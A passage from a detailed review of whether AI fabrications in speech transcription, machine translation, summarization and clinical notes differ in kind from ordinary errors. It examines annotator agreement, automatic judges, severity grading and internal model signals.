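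Planted errors have a similar effect. Atwany and colleagues shuffled 50 of their 500 transcripts so that each was paired with the wrong recording. If the annotators agreed on all 50, their agreement on the other 450 was about 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 for the full set. Planted errors matter more in *LongNovel*, where about half of the hallucinated summaries in the test set came from language models instructed to insert a particular type of error. Its two annotators, both language-processing researchers, could also compare each hallucinated summary with a faithful counterpart, which makes an invented event much easier to find. The perfect kappa for fabricated events is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the annotators did equally well on wrong numbers, relationships and causes.

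Finally, annotators agreed more after discussing their disagreements. Bao and colleagues had them work alone first, and in that round alpha was sometimes as low as 0, no better than chance. It rose considerably after the discussion. The annotators had instructions to keep their judgments if they were confident, so the rise was not simply due to pressure to conform. Bao and colleagues attribute it to how easily even experienced people miss a hallucination. That is plausible for small errors in long passages, but the published values don't show how often annotators had missed an error rather than seen it and judged it differently.

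### Automatic judges compared with people

Software has had mixed results so far in telling fabrication from ordinary error, though one might expect it to succeed if the line is clear enough for people to follow. Some of the results are hard to interpret.

Atwany and colleagues compared their annotators with two language models and with Frieske and Shi's three-part threshold test.

| Pair | Agreement |
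|---|---|
| Two people | 0.71 |
| A person and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| A person and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini and the threshold test | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and the threshold test | 0.14 |
| A person and the threshold test | 0.00 |

If the last figure is raw agreement, 0.00 on a yes-or-no question means that the test was wrong about every transcript, and reversing its answers would make it a perfect detector. Yet in one of the paper's own examples, both the annotators and the test decided that "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" was not a hallucination for "hungry action hippos fruit". The scores may therefore be corrected for chance after all. A chance-corrected statistic would be about 0 for a test that hardly ever finds a hallucination, and this one found none in the six examples that the paper prints. If the scores are corrected,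 the 0.71 between people is considerably better than it seems, although the threshold test still does badly.

The two language models agreed with each other more than either agreed with a person, and more than two people agreed with each other. This doesn't make the models better judges, because similar training may have given them tendencies that lead to the same verdicts, right or wrong.

Barański and colleagues tried the same two models on HALAS, using transcripts by Whisper large v3. Both agreed poorly with the human labels, even though they could see the correct text. GPT-4o mini caught 63% of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, but only 30% of those it flagged had one. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 36%, and about half of its flags were right. It classified about 84.5% of all transcripts correctly, but only about 15% contained a hallucination, so a program that never flagged anything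 would have done just as well. Converted to kappa, agreement with the human labels is about 0.25 for GPT-4o mini and 0.33 for Gemini. The annotators' kappa of 0.87 covers all seven recognizers and so isn't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

This may be partly because the models were not following the annotators' rule. A text comparison shows changes in wording and meaning, whereas the annotators listened for words that matched nothing in the audio. Barański and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the human labels, using seven text measures such as word error rate and perplexity. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of hallucinations found, was 55%, compared with 41% and 42% for the language models. This is still far below human performance, but it suggests that software can learn some of the annotators' convention from examples.

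In summarization, automatic judges have done worst on the cases that researchers chose for being difficult. Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors on summaries they had picked because five detectors disagreed about them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of acceptable ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored between 45% and 58%, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Low scores were to be expected from the five detectors used to pick the summaries, but the others, including GPT-4 Turbo, were hardly better, so the summaries seem to be difficult for software in general.

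Chang and colleagues also found that ambiguous errors are harder to detect than full hallucinations. In a full hallucination, the answer adds a whole argument. An ambiguous error might turn "consensus" into "unanimity" or present an argument for a proposal as one against it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best detector scored 0.95 on full hallucinations and 0.85 on ambiguous errors, partly because they had trained it only on full hallucinations. A method that counts shared words and needs no training fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

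*LongNovel* (August 2026) tested newer models on summaries of long stretches of fiction, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Balanced accuracy was 0.79–0.83 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 0.74–0.81 for GPT-5.2-chat, and 0.67–0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with where the line falls, such as marking harmless rewording as wrong, or flagging a hallucination and then giving a "correction" identical to the original sentence. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the events in the wrong order.

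The models assessed one summary at a time, while the human annotators could also see its faithful counterpart, so these scores don't show that the models are worse judges than people. A fair comparison would give both the same task, and newer models might well do better.

### What agreement can and cannot prove

High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule matches a real division among errors. The two Arabic datasets illustrate the difference. A wrong answer that admits doubt is only an error under HalluScore's guidelines but a hallucination under HalluTruthQA's, yet both pairs of annotators reached a kappa above 0.9. If there is only one natural boundary between error and hallucination, they can't both have found it.

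The same thing happens between fields, since "Hanover" for "Hamburg" is a hallucination in Maynez and colleagues' scheme but not in Guerreiro and colleagues'. Each group is consistent with itself because of its training. A more informative test would be to give people wrong outputs, without any definition, and see whether they sort them the same way. If untrained people in several countries all separated the hotel sentence and "thank you for watching" from the misheard dose, it would be hard to dismiss the distinction as a convention of researchers.

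Agreement between judges is still informative, even if it reflects a convention. Judges can apply a convention only to features they can see, and some conventions are easier to follow than others. Guerreiro and colleagues gave the same two translators the same training for all their labels, yet kappa was about twice as high for full detachment as for strong detachment. Training alone can't explain that difference. The most natural explanation is that complete detachment is more conspicuous in the text than partial detachment. This suggests that judges can recognize the extreme case, though not necessarily that a sharp line separates it from everything else.

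Low agreement does not prove that a distinction is unreal. In Chang and colleagues' study, the researchers knew exactly which arguments the model had received, so there was usually a correct answer about whether it had added one. Agreement among the five annotators was still only 0.60, measured by alpha. Their majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels 90% of the time, so much of the disagreement was probably individual error, such as overlooking an argument in a long list. Omissions are easier to judge because an annotator can check the supplied arguments one by one, whereas finding an addition requires comparing everything in the answer with the whole list.

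Annotators sometimes lack the evidence they need to distinguish error from fabrication. For the inaudible recordings in HALAS, nobody can tell by listening whether the transcript resembles what the speaker said. The problem is more general with LLMs, because annotators can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model had learned the right one. They would have to guess, and might well disagree, even if the two cases look completely different inside the model.

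## Whether fabrication is only a more severe error

A fabrication may just be an extreme error, since judges agree most readily about extreme cases. On this view, mishearings, mistranslations and inventions all lie on one scale, and people call an output made up once it is bad enough. Frieske and Shi come close to this view when they write that the main difference between phonetic errors and hallucinations "lies in the severity of the latter". Dale and colleagues call hallucination a more severe problem than omission. They also score detectors on whether the detectors rank outputs with full hallucinations above those with partial ones, and outputs with any hallucination above those with none.

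The view is somewhat plausible. "Good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" is clearly a mishearing, "What about Erasmus?" for "probably I had asthma" could be a mishearing or an invention, and the Annabel passage is clearly invented. These cases could differ only in how far they depart from the source, with no obvious break between error and fabrication.

But Frieske and Shi also say that a hallucination has no phonetic or semantic connection with the utterance, which is a difference of kind rather than only of severity. Their three-part test also excludes gibberish, even though gibberish is about as far from the speech as an output can get. If hallucinations were just the most severe errors, gibberish should qualify.

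"Severity" can also mean how much of the output is wrong, how far the meaning changes, or how much harm follows. The last two columns of the table below are rough judgments that assume ordinary circumstances.

| Output | Kind | Wrong words | Change of meaning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams" | Ordinary error | 1 | Large | Possibly grave |
| "Good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" | Ordinary error | 2 | Large | Slight, as it is obviously wrong |
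| An "okay" that nobody said | Fabrication | 1 | None | None |
| "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about phones | Fabrication | All | Total | Slight |

The two fabrications do not both rank above the two ordinary errors in any column, so fabrications are not always the most severe errors. Four chosen examples can show only that exceptions exist. Whether fabrications are usually worse depends on how real errors are distributed.

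### How much of the output is affected

In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues grade hallucinations by how many words they cover. A hallucination is "word-level" if it covers only one or two words, "partial" if it covers at least three but not all, and "full" if it covers all the words or all but one or two.

The same three grades apply to omissions, so the grade doesn't determine the kind of error. Under this scheme, a single invented word is a hallucination, but a sentence contains none if every word is a recognizable mistranslation.

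The number of words affected is also a poor guide to the damage. One of their English sentences states that after the war, Germans "aren't trusted to have many" submarines. The Arabic translation leaves out "trusted to", which is only a word-level omission, but it makes the sentence about what Germans are able to obtain. Losing the word "not" can do even more damage. By contrast, if a recording contains no speech, every word of its transcript is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a test in which Whisper large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often just repeated acknowledgments or fillers. Most of these hallucinations would hardly matter to anyone, even though they make up the whole transcript.

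### How far the meaning changes

Barański and colleagues graded the inventions in HALAS by their effect on meaning. A minor one has little impact, a moderate one partly obscures the message or shifts its context, and a severe one contradicts or alters the message. The inventions of Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large v3 were mostly minor, though more than 25% were severe. For Whisper large v2 and the two Canary models, the severe share was above 38%. Moderate was the rarest grade for every system.

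If fabrications were by nature the most severe errors, few of them should be minor. Instead, they cluster at both ends of the scale.

The grades, however, come from GPT-4o mini, not from people. The model graded each invention five times, and the majority grade was final. Barański and colleagues report high agreement between those five runs, with a kappa above 0.79. This shows that the model nearly always gives the same answer, but it isn't evidence that people would agree with the grades. The same model was also poor at finding the hallucinations in this dataset.

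The evidence that some inventions are minor doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini's ratings, since human annotators marked the invented words, and many of these were fillers such as "okay". The evidence for severe inventions is less certain. Ten stock phrases account for 83% of Parakeet's inventions, leaving 17% for everything else. If more than 25% of the inventions were severe, then at least 8% must have been stock phrases that GPT-4o mini rated severe. Those ratings may be too harsh, but they could also be right. "Yes" is one of the common inventions, and if an analyst on an earnings call asks whether the company will cut its dividend, an invented "yes" would be serious.

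Barański and colleagues did not grade the mishearings in the same transcripts, so their figures show that inventions vary widely in severity, but not whether they are worse on average than ordinary errors.

### One scale for every translation error

Translation researchers grade different kinds of error on the same scale. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, choose a category for it and grade its severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) adapted this framework for research on machine translation, and *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) still describes MQM as the state of the art.

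The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. Accuracy includes mistranslations, additions, omissions and untranslated text. Whatever the category, the translator chooses between three grades:

- A *major* error costs 5 points. It may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place.
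- A *minor* error costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns punctuation. Readers would notice it, but it loses no meaning.
- A *neutral* remark costs nothing, because it only records a preference.

The one exception is a translation so garbled or so unrelated to the source that the translator can't identify separate errors. She then marks the whole segment as a "non-translation", which carries a penalty of 25 points. This is the maximum for a segment, because translators mark at most five errors in each.

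Suppose three systems translate "Take fifteen milligrams at night" into German. Their outputs, translated back into English, would probably score as follows.

| Output | Category | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fifty milligrams at night. | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Okay, take fifteen milligrams at night. | Addition | Minor | 1 |
| The staff were very friendly and helpful. | Non-translation | Major | 25 |

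The wrong dose gets five times the penalty of the invented "okay". The final score averages several translators' ratings, so if one of three considered the wrong dose minor, it would score (5 + 5 + 1)/3, or about 3.7, still well above the invented "okay" at 1.

The weights are partly a practical choice. *Experts, Errors, and Context* tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave fairly stable rankings while still distinguishing between systems. The original MQM guidelines also have a *critical* grade, and recommend 1, 10 and 100 points for minor, major and critical errors. With those weights, a wrong dose could count a hundred times as much as an "okay". The 2021 study dropped the critical grade because whether an error is critical often depends on how people will use the translation. For example, a wrong dose is critical on a prescription but probably not in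 a novel.

The best argument for the severity view is the 25 points given to the hotel sentence, because the scheme treats its complete detachment as the worst possible result. But garbled text gets the same score, and few people would call that a fabrication. The score also reflects how useless a translation is more than how dangerous it is. A patient who read "fifty milligrams" might take the pills, but one who read about friendly staff would ask for another translation.

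The translators' actual grades also count against the severity view. They assessed ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, including several by humans, and graded these shares of the errors as major:

| Category | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 27.2% | 71.5% |
| Omission | 13.4% | 61.3% |
| Addition | 6.7% | 40.2% |

Additions were the least likely of the three to be major. Non-translations, which may include the worst inventions, are counted separately, but they were very rare. Even if all of them were fabrications, counting them as additions would raise the major share to only about 16% for German and at most 44% for English, still well below the figures for mistranslation.

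A better objection is that many of the additions were not fabrications. Human translators produced only five of the twenty sets of translations but lost about half of the points deducted for additions, perhaps because they added words to make the text read well. The grades are therefore good evidence that unsupported content is often harmless. They are weaker evidence about what machines make up, partly because the systems date from 2020.

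Newer evaluations don't necessarily help. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now asks most annotators to mark errors, grade each as minor or major, and then give the translation an overall score. They don't choose categories, which makes the work quicker. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 results, 49.1% of them major, but none has a category. Nobody can use these grades to compare inventions with mistranslations without first classifying the errors.

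### Harm from invented speech

Harm is harder to grade than meaning because it depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful invented text in Whisper's transcripts of interviews. About 40% of their 13,140 short recordings were of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

They ran the recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. If the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, they checked the result by hand. They found hallucinations for 187 recordings, or 1.4%, in a total of 312 transcripts. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times. They then sorted the inventions by the harm they might do:

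- Nineteen percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people".
- Thirteen percent made false associations, such as invented names, family relationships or health problems.
- Eight percent suggested a false authority, for instance by imitating a video presenter or directing the reader to a website.

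Altogether, 38% fell into at least one of these groups. Many of the rest were merely confusing, and some were loops that preserved the speaker's meaning.

These are harms that the researchers thought the text could cause, not harms that anyone suffered. It is easy to imagine harm from an invented killing in the transcript of a prisoner's phone call. Other examples are less convincing. "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a retelling of Cinderella counts as false authority because the researchers thought such language might mislead children or help scammers.

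Koenecke and colleagues did not grade the harm from ordinary errors, so we can't tell whether 38% is high by comparison. In one of their examples, a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", followed by an invented instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl. They treat the first part as a minor mistake and the second as the hallucination, but for a reader with a peanut allergy, the missing "peanut" would be far more dangerous than the invented instruction.

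Whisper also hallucinated more often on recordings of people with aphasia (1.7%) than on the others (1.2%), and longer pauses made hallucinations more likely. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the system, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings. HALAS contains many hallucinations by Nvidia's recognizers, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI. Koenecke and colleagues had believed it was, because five other companies' services had no comparable problem with the 187 recordings. That test was unfair to Whisper because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed.

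### Harm in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded two kinds of error by the same standard. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, using various prompts and procedures. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and as an omission if the note left out something clinically relevant. Either kind of error was *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

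| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Minor | 107 (56%) | 1,426 (83.3%) |

Hallucinations were more than two and a half times as likely as omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. A hospital trying to protect its patients would therefore have good reason to worry about omissions first.

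Hallucinations also remained more likely than omissions to be major when the notes got worse. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing each note. Compared with an earlier prompt, hallucinations rose from 9 to 54, but the share that were major hardly changed, from 44% to 46%. Omissions rose from 138 to 235, and the share that were major went from 17% to 20%. The 44% is based on only nine hallucinations, but the results suggest that severity depends on the kind of error as well as on the quality of the notes, which gives some support to the idea that hallucinations tend to be worse.

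However, "hallucination" is much broader here than fabrication. Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations (43%) were invented information. Another 56 denied a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 stated a cause that the transcript didn't give. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the denials, which often contradicted what the doctor or patient had said. Many of these could be slips. If a doctor said "fifteen milligrams" and the note said "fifty", that would also count as a hallucination, because the transcript doesn't support it. The results therefore compare adding or changing content with leaving it out, rather than fabrication with ordinary error.

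For the major errors, they also estimated risk by combining an error's likelihood with its possible consequences, from minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. By this measure, the same mistake is a greater risk if it happens more often. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and were testing its prompts, so they had a commercial interest in low error rates. It is less clear why that would affect how they divided the errors into major and minor.

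### Separate but related dimensions

Fabrications range from a harmless "okay" to an invented killing, and ordinary errors range from "good monkey" to a potentially fatal dose. An error's kind and its severity are separate dimensions, since neither can be inferred from the other, but they may be correlated. For instance, a translation completely detached from its source is bound to change the meaning, whereas an ordinary error may leave most of it intact.

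Some researchers now grade the type of error separately from its severity. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh. Each rewrite contained one of three types of change (a fabrication, a contradiction or a subtler distortion of context) at one of three levels (mild, moderate or severe). FaithBench's labels similarly separate additions that readers would welcome from those they wouldn't.

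Because Aristombayeva and colleagues requested every combination, we can't tell from the dataset how often each occurs naturally. It was also hard to vary one dimension without affecting the other. When they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate a sample from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, even the mild fabrications and contradictions scored only about 1.2 to 2. The rewrites also matched their intended type more clearly as the changes became more severe. If people judge in the same way, they will recognize severe fabrications most easily, which could make severity seem to be what defines fabrication. This would also fit the translators' much higher agreement on full detachment than on partial detachment.

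### Whether readers notice

Defenders of the severity view could reply that fluent inventions are more dangerous than these grades suggest, because readers don't notice them. Frieske and Shi point out that someone reading a lecture transcript may not be listening to the lecture. Koenecke and colleagues argue that a reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented quotation can permanently change their impression of the speaker.

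This is a good reason to worry about fluent errors, but it applies to ordinary errors as well as fabrications, because either kind can fit its surroundings and be hard to notice. "Orchestra violence" is easy to correct because it makes no sense, but a reader without the recording has little chance of catching a plausible error like "fifty milligrams". "Thank you for watching" is also fluent, but it is obviously out of place in a doctor's notes.

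There is little direct evidence about what readers notice. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations on recordings without speech, holds that reviewers can recognize and remove most hallucinations that occur on speech. This is plausible for the stock phrases, but it assumes that somebody reviews the transcript. Bao and colleagues noted that even experienced annotators easily miss hallucinations in summaries.

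In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several LLMs over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and other surface features, and they accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria such as correctness and relevance, which the study had defined separately.

These results support the worry about fluency, but the wrong answers included factual mistakes and bad reasoning as well as inventions. A direct test would put equally plausible mistakes and inventions into the same documents and count how many of each readers catch. If readers missed both equally often, the danger would come from plausibility rather than the kind of error.

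## Whether fabrications arise differently inside speech and translation systems

Readers judge an output by its text, but a fabrication might also differ from an ordinary error in how the system produced it. Speech recognition and translation are good places to look for such a difference, because both have a source to check the output against. Evidence of a separate origin should meet three standards:

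- It should compare fabrications with ordinary errors. A signal that separates fabrications from correct outputs may show only that something went wrong.
- The outputs should occur naturally, since a failure that researchers provoke may have causes of its own.
- Ideally, changing some component of the system should affect one kind of failure and spare the other. Without such an experiment, the signal could be a side effect of the failure and reveal nothing about its cause.

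### Confidence, attention and source contribution

The simplest internal signal is the system's confidence in its own output. *Sequence log-probability* averages the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to each token it wrote. For a source x and a translation of L tokens, it is

(1/L) Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If every token had a probability of 0.8, the score would be ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If every token had a probability of 0.3, it would be about −1.20.

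*Attention* is the mechanism by which a system draws on different parts of the source as it writes. For each new token, it gives the source tokens weights that add up to 1. These weights are an unreliable record of what the system used, because a large weight on a small vector contributes little. In the NLLB-200 translation model, Dale and colleagues found that about 75% of the weight usually goes to the marker that ends the source sentence, probably because the vector for that marker is much smaller than the others.

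*ALTI* is a source attribution method that, like the one Voita and colleagues used, calculates how much the source and the translation written so far each contribute to every translated token. It splits each layer's output into parts that come from individual tokens, works out how much each part adds to the total, and follows these contributions through the network. The source contribution of a whole translation is the source's share averaged over all the translated tokens.

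### Detectors that catch one kind and miss the other

Guerreiro and colleagues ran ten detection methods on their hallucinated translations and on the translations with ordinary errors, and found three differences.

- Several methods usually flagged the same hallucination, whereas only one method flagged most ordinary errors.
- Hallucinations were less stable. The researchers had the system translate each sentence ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The new versions differed more from the original when the original was a hallucination.
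- COMET-QE, a program that estimates the quality of a translation without a reference text, was good at catching ordinary errors. But it found fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of uncertainty did, and it missed nearly all the fully detached ones.

They conclude that hallucinations have very different properties from other errors. The outputs occurred naturally and the comparison is the right one, but there are two reasons for caution.

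The ten methods being compared also selected the sample. Most of COMET-QE's choices were ordinary errors, so the sample necessarily contains many ordinary errors that COMET-QE can catch. COMET-QE may therefore look better at catching them than it is in general. But the selection doesn't easily explain why COMET-QE missed hallucinations that other methods found.

The other is that a difference of degree could produce much the same pattern. Suppose translations differ only in how bad they are, and five detectors work independently, each flagging a slightly bad translation 5% of the time and a terrible one 50% of the time. If only flagged translations enter the sample, 90% of the slightly bad ones will have a single flag, compared with 16% of the terrible ones. The instability under dropout could also be a matter of degree, if a system becomes more erratic as it performs worse.

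COMET-QE's results are harder to explain this way, because a program that measures how bad a translation is should catch the worst ones most easily. But COMET-QE is separate from the translation system and takes only the source sentence and the translation as input. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that it fails because such programs are trained on few really bad translations. If so, the failure comes from a gap in COMET-QE's training and isn't evidence about what happens inside the translation system. COMET-QE also did well on repetitive hallucinations, so it doesn't fail on hallucinations as a whole.

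Ordinary errors also differed in which methods detected them best. An attention-based method was by far the best at finding omissions, and a program trained to spot replaced words was the best at finding wrong names. If such differences were enough to make a type of error a separate kind of failure, omissions and wrong names would each be separate kinds too.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested a remedy on 200 translations with low sequence log-probability. They used dropout to generate ten alternatives to each and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by two thirds. They attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation, since the same system could usually produce a good translation after a small disturbance. However, the remedy also corrected most of the ordinary errors, so it does not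 separate them from hallucinations. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair.

### How much comes from the source

A low source contribution would be a more direct sign of detachment, since it would mean that the system was hardly using the sentence it had to translate. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested this on the same system and translations with ALTI, which had not been used to choose the sample.

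The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for three measures. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation from the comparison group, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Measure | All hallucinations | Fully detached |
|---|---|---|
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 84.9% | 98.7% |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0% | 93.5% |
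| COMET-QE | 70.2% | 66.1% |

Correct translations made up most of the comparison group, so these figures don't meet the first standard. But Dale and colleagues also plotted each group's scores separately. Ordinary errors had about the same source contribution as correct translations, and fully detached hallucinations had much less. If source contribution fell steadily as translations got worse, ordinary errors should have scored between the other two groups. Strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one resembling full hallucinations and the other resembling ordinary errors. These results are the best evidence from translation that some fabrications have a separate origin. They also suggest that the boundary inside the system divides the strongly detached category, which human translators found hard to apply.

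The result is weakened because ALTI averages over the whole sentence. If the source normally contributes 60% but contributes only 30% for one word out of twenty, the average is still 58.5%, which looks normal. An ordinary error often affects only a word or two, so the system might briefly detach from the source without visibly changing the score. Dale and colleagues ask whether the two clusters reflect detachment or just the proportion of hallucinated words.

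Measuring each word separately would help. Dale and colleagues did this in *HalOmi* and found that source contribution identified hallucinated words better than log-probability did, but they compared hallucinated words with all other words and didn't report how mistranslated words scored.

The 2022 study also used source contribution to choose between alternative translations, and three annotators judged the results for 200 sentences. Choosing the alternative with the highest source contribution removed about as many hallucinations as choosing by COMET-QE, but it left more ordinary errors. This would be expected if hallucinations come from a lack of source influence and ordinary errors mostly don't. However, COMET-QE also had an advantage on ordinary errors because it is trained to tell them from correct translations. The experiment falls short of the third standard because the researchers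 selected among finished translations and did not change how the system produced them.

### A frozen pattern

A second study, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, complicates this account. Researchers at the University of Maryland provoked hallucinations in an English-Chinese system by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting an extra one. They compared 2,200 of these hallucinations with the system's translations of the unaltered sentences and found that the hallucinations drew slightly more on the source, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

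The pattern of contributions did change. In a normal translation, the source words that contribute most change as the system moves through the sentence, but in the hallucinations the same few words, often near the beginning, dominated at almost every step. To measure this, the researchers calculated how similar the contributions were at neighbouring steps. High similarity means that the pattern barely changes from one step to the next.

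A very small classifier trained on provoked hallucinations and tested on natural ones had an AUC of 91.4% for German to English and 96.5% for English to Chinese. Without the measure of similarity between steps, these figures fell to 76.6% and 80.0%, so the frozen pattern also occurs in natural hallucinations.

The comparison group is also better than in most studies because it includes many faulty translations. Of the translations that annotators judged not to be hallucinations, 35% in the German test and 48% in the Chinese one had some other fault. A classifier that only detected faults would have raised many false alarms on these. The study's classifier did raise some, most often for incomprehensible translations whose phrases still matched the source, followed by incomplete ones. The study gives no separate AUC for faulty translations, so it is unclear how well the signal distinguishes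 hallucinations from other errors.

The classifier missed one output that annotators had called a detached hallucination, in which a German clause about goods sent to an exhibition became "in which you will be exclusive", along with other nonsense. The researchers think that in such cases the model mistranslated a long passage with rare or unfamiliar words, without the abnormal behavior they had found in other hallucinations. If they are right, outputs that look equally detached can arise in different ways.

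The two studies' findings on source contribution do not necessarily conflict, because one measured natural hallucinations with ALTI and the other measured provoked ones with a different attribution method. A system could also draw heavily on the source while still focusing on the same few words.

A system's confidence in its output is a less consistent sign of fabrication. Sequence log-probability worked best among the methods Guerreiro and colleagues tested that need no reference text, but in the Maryland tests the system's own probabilities were no better than guessing, with AUCs of 37.7% and 49.8%. Those tests used European Union legislation and talks, while the systems had trained mostly on other kinds of text. The researchers found that a faithful translation could have a low probability if it contained rare words, and a hallucination made of common words could have a high one.

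### Eighteen translation directions

*HalOmi* shows that some of these results carry over poorly to other systems and languages. Dale and colleagues tested a method that compares a translation's attention weights with those of good translations. They reproduced its good performance on the German-English data, but across 18 translation directions it scored 53%, close to chance. Ignoring the attention paid to the end marker hardly helped.

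They also created artificial errors by weakening the layers that connect the translation to the source, reducing their output to 30% of its normal strength. In the table below, the scores work like an AUC, except that a detector must also rank more extensive faults above less extensive ones. The last row uses ALTI in reverse, to measure how much the translation used each source word.

| Method | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations | Natural omissions |
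|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 79% | 72% | 56% |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 74% | 83% | 48% |
| Attention anomaly | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Use of each source word | 58% | 69% | 77% |

ALTI detects artificial hallucinations better than log-probability does, but it is worse at detecting natural ones. This remained true when the researchers matched the two sets for the types of fault they contained. Artificial hallucinations are produced by weakening the model's connection to the source, which is the failure ALTI measures, while natural hallucinations seem to be more varied. This is a good reason to insist on natural outputs when testing detectors.

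The reduction is also an experiment on an internal component. It made translations worse overall, but the annotators labeled only hallucinations and omissions, so the results don't show whether the reduction affected ordinary mistranslations.

The last column contains some of the clearest evidence that hallucinations and omissions leave different traces. ALTI detects hallucinations but is no better than chance at detecting omissions, while the reversed measure is good at detecting omissions but weak on hallucinations. The outputs are natural, and the researchers looked for omissions only among translations without hallucinations. The result is partly a matter of logic, though, since a system that leaves out a phrase has not used it. Omissions are also the ordinary errors that are easiest to tell from inventions. It is harder to tell an invented word from a mistranslated one, and none of these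 scores isolates that comparison.

### Whisper's internal states

In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fabrication inside Whisper large v3, a speech recognition model. Its encoder turns sound into vectors, and its decoder writes the text, producing a vector for every token at each of its 32 layers. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the decoder's vectors whether a transcript in HALAS, the dataset of hand-marked hallucinations, contained one.

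A simple classifier that used one layer reached an AUC of up to 82%, and the middle layers worked best. A more complex one that read the vectors for the whole transcript in sequence reached 87.6% in cross-validation and 85.0% on the separate test portion. A classifier based on Whisper's own warning signs (its average log-probability, a measure of repetitiveness, and its estimate of the chance that nobody is speaking) had an F1 score of only 23.6%, compared with 62.1% for the sequence classifier.

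So Whisper's internal states contain information about inventions that its confidence values lack. But the figures provide little evidence about mishearings, because HALAS marks only inventions and loops. It puts all other transcripts, correct or misheard, in a single "non-hallucinated" class. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing bad transcripts in general.

Character error rate, which counts wrong letters without distinguishing mishearings from inventions, reached an AUC of 81.9% on HALAS. The sequence classifier does only a little better, though it needs no reference text. Jasiński and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a recognizer's internal states indicated whether its word error rate was high or low. A better test would leave out the correct transcripts and check whether the classifier can still distinguish inventions from mishearings. HALAS has corrected reference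 texts, so researchers could run this test on existing data.

Jasiński and colleagues compared the sequence classifier with a language model and with a classifier that used text measures. All three caught 39% of the inventions, mostly those of several words, and all three missed 12%, almost all of which were single function words such as "was" or "the". A short invention may leave too faint a trace to detect. Inserting "the" where grammar calls for it may also arise in the same way as ordinary errors, even if nobody said the word. In that case, a division inside the model would match the definitions that require a longer stretch of unrelated text better than the HALAS rule.

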